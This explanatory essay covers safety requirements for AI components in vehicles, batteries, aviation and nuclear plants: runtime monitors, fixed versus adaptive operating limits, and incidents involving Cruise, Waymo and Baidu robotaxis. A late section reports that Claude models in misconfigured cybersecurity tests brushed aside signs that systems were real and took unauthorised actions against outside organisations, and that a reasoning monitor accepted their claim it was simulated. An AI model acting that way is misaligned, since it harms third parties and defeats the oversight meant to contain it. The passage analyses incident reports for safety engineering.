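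Engineers do have some evidence that a camera and a lidar won't fail together. Lidar doesn't need daylight, for example, so darkness is unlikely to defeat both. Engineers can also test for shared causes by filling the washing station with steam instead of waiting for steam to build up on its own. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on someone thinking of the steam, so the claim that a detector meets its limit depends on how complete the team's list of hazards is.

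### Bounding the component from outside

The alternative is to give the most demanding requirement to a monitor. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that engineers can develop a monitor to a high integrity level because it is simple. The complex component does the normal work, and the monitor may perform worse because it only has to keep the system safe.

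This works best when the safe range is fixed or someone else supplies it. If an AI component controlled the syringe pump's rate, a monitor could stop the pump whenever the rate exceeded the prescribed one. The monitor would not need any other information about the patient. The steering limit on the German road-works truck worked for the same reason.

Detecting people is harder to bound, because a monitor that checks whether the detector has missed someone has to find that person itself. In the depot, the monitor could use a cruder test and stop the van for any solid object in its path, without identifying it. It would then detect a crouching worker as readily as a standing one. But the van would also stop for an empty box or a sheet of plastic, and steam could still interfere with the lidar.

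The Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends monitors in many cases. It gives the example of an AI assistant that approves routine work but may not approve anything related to safety without human oversight. It also suggests auditing the model regularly, and warns that an AI component can require a safety system to act more often, which increases the risk that it responds wrongly.

In the depot example, suppose a monitor stops the van in 999 of every 1,000 cases where a missed person would otherwise lead to a faster collision. The detector may then miss one person in 100 instead of one in 100,000, and 300 encounters without a miss would be enough to support that. The detector still needs a requirement, because if it misses one person in 10, the monitor has to act ten times as often and there will be ten times as many collisions as the budget allows.

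The monitor's figure is also difficult to verify. The monitor has to work in encounters where the detector misses a person, and these may be difficult for any sensor. To support a figure of 999 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 of those encounters without a monitor failure. If the detector misses one person in 100, collecting that many in normal operation would again take 300,000 encounters. Engineers can save time by switching the detector off on a test track, but this would test the monitor in ordinary situations instead of the ones that cause real misses.

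BMW's design combines both approaches. Normal driving uses a comfort channel that has no safety requirement to avoid the obstacle. Simple checks on the three sensor channels trigger emergency braking if the comfort channel does not respond enough. The checks and the vote are fixed rules, but the perception models that feed them are neural networks and so still need performance figures.

When the team simulated the partly blocked lane, the risk of severe injury was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all situations together. (The figures are illustrative, like the others in BMW's example.) High speed caused most of the risk, because the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed longer to stop. Shortening the delay in the sensor software would have caused more false braking, and lowering the top speed would have made the system much less useful. The team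 instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. This brought the risk within the budget without improving any of the detectors.

### Faults in a battery-charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues examined the pattern in a component that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. In extreme cases this leads to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. In the proposed design, a monitor uses voltage and temperature to block the estimate before that happens.

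The researchers tested how the AI component reacts to faulty inputs. The component is a neural network that reads 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature and predicts the charge as a percentage. The computer stores each measurement as 64 binary digits, or bits. In each run, the researchers forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge. They left out the first two bits because a fault there could crash the program instead of changing the estimate. The remaining 62 bits, three inputs and two kinds of fault give 372 combinations. The researchers compared each set of predictions with those from the correct data.

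Faults in the bits that set a number's overall size caused large errors, while many other faults had almost no effect. Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. But when bits were stuck at 0, the temperature data changed the most, and those faults changed the predictions the least. Engineers could not have predicted the danger from the size of the input errors alone, because the network weights each input differently and those weights are hidden.

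The effect also depended on the battery's charge. One voltage fault did little until the charge fell below about 44%, because above that level the affected bit already had the value that the fault forced on it. A test that ended with the battery half full would not have revealed the fault's later effect.

These results are good evidence that the estimator needs protection, but they don't show that the monitor provides it, because Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for later work. Their data also came only from discharging, although overcharging is the main danger. They expect similar results for charging.

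They also state that the pattern depends on the monitor being able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise, that component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their own design does not fully meet this condition. They assign several problems to the AI component, including a signal that sticks at a plausible value and one that oscillates. The monitor also uses voltage, the input whose faults caused the largest errors. If it reads the same stuck signal as the network, the fault could cause errors in both.

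### Limiting how critical an AI function may be

A regulator can also restrict which functions may use AI. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and forbids safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their oversight.

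Under such a limit, a manufacturer that wants to use AI in a more critical function has to design the aircraft so that something else prevents the worst outcomes. This encourages designers to use conventional backups, and nobody has to agree on a failure rate for the model.

It also has a drawback. EASA (2026) acknowledges that some AI applications can improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. If a model could warn pilots of a danger that no existing instrument detects, keeping it out of the cockpit could lead to deaths. The case for allowing the model is strongest when it only adds a warning, because a missed warning leaves the crew no worse off than before. That stops being true once pilots rely on the warning and watch for the danger less carefully. EASA likewise cautions that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

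The European rules are changing. In September 2026, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the agency had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on new technical guidance, which extends to systems that operate with little or no human intervention and to models that learn by trial and error.

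General industry and carmakers are also waiting for firmer rules. An ISO/IEC report from January 2024 describes AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. In 2023, the two bodies approved work on a specification, TS 22440, to turn that report into preliminary requirements, with publication planned for 2026. ISO lists the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. The most useful addition would be a worked method for deriving a model's allowable error rate from a vehicle's risk limit.

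### Evidence that would favour each side

The case for assigning the safety goal to the learned component would be much stronger if tests before release reliably predicted failures in service. A developer could publish the predicted miss rate for each condition, then compare it with the actual rate over the next few hundred thousand encounters. The comparison would have to include several retrained versions, since one good prediction could be luck. Developers could also measure how often separately trained sensors miss the same person. If that rate were close to the product of the sensors' individual miss rates, developers would have good reason to rely on redundancy.

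Supporters of monitors need to test complete systems with the monitor switched on. For the battery, researchers could repeat the 372 combinations during charging, feed the same faulty signals to the monitor, and count how many dangerous estimates it lets through. For vehicles, they could replay encounters that real detectors missed, since staged encounters may be too easy. They should also report how often the monitor stops the system unnecessarily, because an operator who loses an hour a day to false stops will be tempted to loosen the limits or switch the monitor off.

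For now, it makes sense to decide goal by goal. A monitor should enforce any goal that a fixed rule can express, such as a limit on a drug rate or a van's top speed, because engineers can check the rule directly. When a goal depends on recognising something, such as people on the depot floor, the detector will need a numerical requirement even with a monitor around it. If the team can't gather enough evidence that the detector meets that requirement, it can still rely less on the detector, for example by keeping vans below 10 mph wherever people may walk.

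## How safety goals limit a system in service

Keeping vans below 10 mph wherever people may walk works only if the system can detect where people are walking. Engineers set such limits before the depot opens, but once it is running, floors get wet, sensors get dirty and someone leaves a gate open. Some safety engineers want to fix every operating limit in advance, along with the response when a system crosses it. Others want the system to estimate the risk as it runs and adjust its own limits, so that vans go faster when the floor is empty and slower when it is crowded.

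### Fixed limits at a nuclear plant

The nuclear industry has a well-developed system of fixed limits. A British plant's licence requires the operator to identify the limits and conditions for safe operation in a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, explains how operators should derive them.

Many of the limits come from design basis analysis, in which engineers assume that a serious fault has occurred and check that the plant's protection can handle it. The resulting rules might set a maximum temperature, a minimum number of working pumps or the point at which automatic protection starts. Other rules keep the risk analysis's assumptions true. For example, if the analysis assumed that staff do a hazardous task ten times a year, a rule can limit them to that number.

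Operators have to be able to measure what a rule limits. Reactor operators cannot directly read the heat flow at the surface of the fuel cladding, so the rule should limit pressures and temperatures they can read. It should also allow for instrument error, so that the true value is safe whenever the reading is within the limit.

ONR illustrates the margins with a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. Suppose analysis shows that four canisters in the box are safe but cannot show that five are. The safety limit is four, protective measures must prevent the box from holding more than two, and the rule for normal work allows only one. A worker who adds a second canister by mistake breaks the rule, but the box is still two canisters below the safety limit.

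For many breaches at power plants, the rules also specify what staff must do and how quickly. In one of ONR's examples, a reactor normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps. With three, it may run for perhaps 24 hours, possibly at lower power. With two, it may run for less time before staff must shut it down in a controlled way. The rules allow this time because a shutdown has its own risks.

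These limits change with the state of the plant, but engineers have analysed each permitted state beforehand, so staff only have to establish which one applies.

### Four limits for the depot

The detection requirement for the depot's goal on faster collisions assumes that the building's sensors detect people at 25 metres, that a fast van comes across someone in its path once every 10 hours, and that it brakes at 4 m/s² half a second after detection. The operator needs limits that keep these assumptions true:

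| Limit | Assumption it protects | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: 25 mph on a dry floor, 15 mph on a wet one | Vans can stop within 25 metres | The central computer slows the vans |
| Zone: vans exceed 10 mph only while all access gates are shut | Fast vans rarely meet people | Every van in the zone slows to below 10 mph |
| Detection health: sensors detect fixed test markers in each aisle | Sensors detect people at 25 metres | Vans in that aisle slow to below 10 mph |
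| Stop rule: a fast van misses no more than two paths in a row | The van's path is up to date | The van brakes to a stop |

If a wet floor halves a van's braking force, its stopping distance at 25 mph rises from 21 metres to about 37, which is more than the 25 metres at which its sensors detect people. At 15 mph on the same floor, the van needs about 15 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 10 metres.

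The stop rule replaces the 3-second wait for a lost radio link. A fast van has about 4 metres to spare when the sensors detect someone at 25 metres, and it covers those 4 metres in about a third of a second. The central computer sends a path ten times a second, so the van has to start braking at the third missed path.

The detection-health check is the weakest of the four. No instrument can show that a detector is currently missing fewer than one person in 100,000. Test markers reveal steam, dirt or a camera knocked out of position, but not a detector's difficulty with crouching people. The operator could also test each aisle regularly with a crouching dummy.

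### Leaving the operational design domain

On public roads, an operational design domain (ODD) also covers weather, road type and time of day. The vehicle and its operator monitor these by comparing sensor readings, maps and forecasts with the permitted conditions.

The operator can also narrow the ODD when it discovers a problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding might occur. The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

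A vehicle can also leave its ODD before anyone can react, for instance in a sudden rainstorm. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended conditions. When handing control to a person isn't practical, they want developers to show that the system remains safe outside those conditions too.

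An automated vehicle that cannot continue safely usually goes into a minimal risk condition, such as standing still on the hard shoulder. *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a vehicle to seek one. These include power failures, lost radio links, fog, unclear road markings, passengers who interfere with the controls, and situations the designers never considered.

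Kröger and Brettin stress that "minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be too high. If a car stops in a motorway lane, a remote operator has to decide whether to leave it there or move it, even though the car may be faulty and the connection could fail partway. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle drive on only after the vehicle or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone, but they don't specify what to do if it remains.

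When many vehicles stop at once, they can also block roads that ambulances need, even though stopping may be the best choice for a single faulty car. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries, and police suspected a system failure.

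Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should not drive in places where a stop would be unacceptable, even if it can drive there well. This seems right, and it would make the ODD depend on where a vehicle can stop as well as on what it can detect. Fleet operators would also have to consider how many vehicles might stop in the same place.

### The Cruise accident

A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can injure someone. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath it.

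Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions to avoid causing another. This was a sensible goal, but it relied on the software correctly identifying the type of collision. The software classified this one as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the company's staff had failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging, so the authorities had to assess the danger without this key fact. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

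The dragging would not have happened under a fixed rule that the car stays where it is after any collision until a person has checked. But on a motorway, the same rule would leave damaged cars standing in fast traffic. The operator could limit the rule to slower streets, where a stationary car is less dangerous. On those streets, the car would not have to identify what it had hit.

### Finding out that an assumption is false

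The depot's collision limit is so low that its vans would need about 150 years of operation to provide enough evidence that they meet it, so the operator needs earlier warning of problems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The most important claim might be that a car does not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim might be that it stays at least a metre away from them. If the car keeps coming closer than that, the operator can tell that something is wrong before anyone is hurt.

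In the depot, the most useful indicator may be how often fast vans meet people. The 50 vans should have about 190 such encounters a week. If they have 380, the operator will notice within a week that people are entering the zone twice as often as the engineers assumed. To keep the depot within its budget, the detector could then miss at most one person in 200,000, instead of one in 100,000.

An indicator is useful only if someone has to act on it:

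| Observation | False assumption | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| One van often passes within a metre of people | This van's sensors and brakes work properly | The dispatcher withdraws the van, and the maintenance team inspects it |
| Most vans do so | Planned paths leave enough room | The operator slows the fleet, and engineers revise the planning software |
| Fast vans meet people twice as often as expected | Access controls keep people out | The depot manager restores control of the gates, and vans stay below 10 mph until then |
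| A van detects someone whom the building's sensors missed | The building's sensors detect nearly everyone | The central computer slows vans in that area, and engineers investigate |

The last indicator is especially valuable because it compares two separate sets of sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a safety check is useless if it relies on wrong information about the surroundings. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", so it never correctly predicted her path. If the depot counted close passes using only the building's sensors, the count would leave out anyone those sensors had missed.

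ONR also warns that if the thresholds for reporting to the regulator are too low, ordinary variation will trigger many trivial reports. The depot could record every close pass but alert the regulator only when the weekly rate exceeds what the safety case allows.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and wait until the signals end. Waymo's cars had to do the same, but they also had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The two functions had apparently worked together until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

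NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of its response:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

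Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports.

Monitoring found a case early, but the first cars received the fix 44 days later. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo's recall report lists only software changes. Pausing at those times would have lost the company more business than avoiding flooded roads did, but it would have protected the children while engineers worked on the fix.

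The district's letter also counted five violations after Waymo had said that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.

A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the US accident investigators' preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

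In this case the false assumption was that the person's answer would be more reliable than the car's cautious behavior. Waymo could require a second person to confirm the answer before a car drives past a possible school bus. That would delay traffic slightly but reduce the risk of a wrong "no" killing a child.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall was adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

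Citations are a poor indicator because they depend on a camera or a police officer recording the violation. A better indicator would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on too early. Someone would need to check a sample of the video independently, in case the cars had failed to recognise some buses.

### When to lift a restriction

Operators also need a rule for when to end temporary limits. In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six cases in Phoenix in which its cars had driven past closure signs into planned motorway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

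On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Some did not recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and began to resume it on 25 June, after a software update.

The first measures evidently did not cover all the ways a car could enter roadworks. Before lifting a restriction, an operator should therefore test the system against the whole safety goal, not just for the cause of the latest incident. Here the goal is that cars do not drive through roadworks at speed.

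### Approving model updates in advance

Waymo's August release shows that an update can violate a safety goal that the previous version met. But if developers needed a new approval for every retrained model, improvements, including safety fixes, would arrive slowly.

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for an AI device should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, specify how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change goes through the normal process.

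For example, a manufacturer might sell software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if that version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one on a separate set of test scans. The manufacturer would need a new application to extend the software from adults to children.

Such a plan limits changes without freezing the model, but it depends on choosing the right tests. Waymo changed how its cars predict other road users, and the harm appeared in how the cars behaved around school buses. The August release could have passed a plan that tested only prediction accuracy. The tests should cover every safety goal that the changed component can affect, for instance by replaying recorded school-bus encounters before each release.

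*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives an example of a similar side effect. An AI system that decides which turbine maintenance to skip can indirectly affect reactor safety. If less maintenance makes the turbine trip more often, the reactor also shuts down more often, which puts extra demand on its protection systems.

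### Letting the system assess its own risk

Fixed limits have to suit a range of conditions, so they are often too strict or too loose. Suppose the depot's fast vans meet a person once every 100 hours at night but once an hour during a change of shift. To stay within the budget for missed people, the detector can miss at most one person in 10,000 at night but only one in a million during the shift change. A timetable could slow the vans at set times, but if a late delivery brings a crowd onto the floor at 10 p.m., only a system that responds to current conditions will slow them.

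In dynamic risk assessment, a system estimates its risk while it runs. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) argues that self-adaptive systems should weigh risk alongside cost and benefit in every decision, and finds that their decisions have largely left out risk so far. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that a safety argument written once can become obsolete as conditions change.

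*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a method and applies it to object detection in automated valet parking, which is similar to the depot. Engineers first use hazard analysis and fault trees to find the conditions that affect detection, then put these into a Bayesian network together with the uncertainty in the data and the model. During operation, the system enters its current observations into the network, which calculates the expected performance and the uncertainty of that estimate. A vehicle could then slow down when detection is probably poor or when the estimate is too uncertain.

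The estimate is hard to assure, partly because the system may be unable to determine its operating conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that even the presence of rain can be uncertain, and that existing monitors usually report only whether a vehicle has broken a constraint, not the probability of failure.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying a maximum failure rate for a defined range of conditions, with a monitor that triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre when conditions fall outside that range. But demonstrating its example limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would take at least 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

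The most serious problem is that the same fault can affect both the detector and the risk estimate. If steam hides people at the washing station, the detector misses them, so the system counts few people, estimates a low risk and lets the vans speed up. A fixed limit of 10 mph at the washing station would not have this weakness.

### When Claude models misjudged their surroundings

Language models can also misjudge their own risk. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

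The goal was to keep a model practising attacks from affecting anything real. Anthropic and its evaluation partner relied on isolation to achieve this, and the instructions stated that the model had no internet access. But the test environments had been misconfigured and were connected to the internet. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

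The models therefore had to judge whether their actions could do harm. Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and took harmful actions to complete their tasks. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

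The models erred towards continuing the task, which is the main danger in letting a system relax its own limits. Some monitors were vulnerable to the same errors. In later tests, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

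The response was slow at first because nobody had noticed the broken assumption. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. The initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating.

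A simple check could have exposed the problem much sooner. Before and during each test, a separate program could try to reach an outside address and stop the test if it succeeded. This check would not depend on the model's judgement.

For now, it is probably best to let a system tighten its limits but not exceed a fixed maximum. The depot's computer could slow the vans whenever it estimated a high risk, but it could never let them drive faster than the four limits allow. Only people could raise those limits, after reviewing the evidence. If the computer's estimate were wrong, the depot would usually lose some time. But stopping can be dangerous, so engineers would also have to fix in advance where and how vans may stop.

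### Comparing fixed and adaptive limits in service

The depot could compare fixed speed limits with adaptive ones under the same maximum by choosing between them at random each day. Collisions would be too rare to compare, so the test would count how often vans pass within a metre of someone. Suppose this happens in 1% of encounters under fixed limits and half as often under adaptive limits. The operator would need about 4,700 encounters under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take just under a year at about 10,000 encounters a year. Sensors separate from the main detector should count the close passes, so that the total includes people the detector misses.

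The operator should also check the risk estimates. If the system estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a close pass on each of 50,000 trips, there should be about 50 close passes. This check matters most for trips on which the system judged the risk low and let the vans drive at the maximum speed. If close passes on those trips are much more common than predicted, the operator should not raise the maximum. If the predictions stay accurate across seasons and after several model updates, the operator has a good case for giving the system more freedom.

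A comparison of the two policies also needs the number of stops, how long each one lasted, and whether it blocked anyone. A policy with fewer close passes could still be worse overall if it often left vans stopped in front of fire exits.

Regulators could compare how long robotaxi companies take to restrict operation after the first known event. Waymo took less than a day with the flooded road, but its first school-bus fix took 44 days to reach any car. If long delays are common, that would be a strong argument for letting vehicles tighten their own limits without waiting for a committee.
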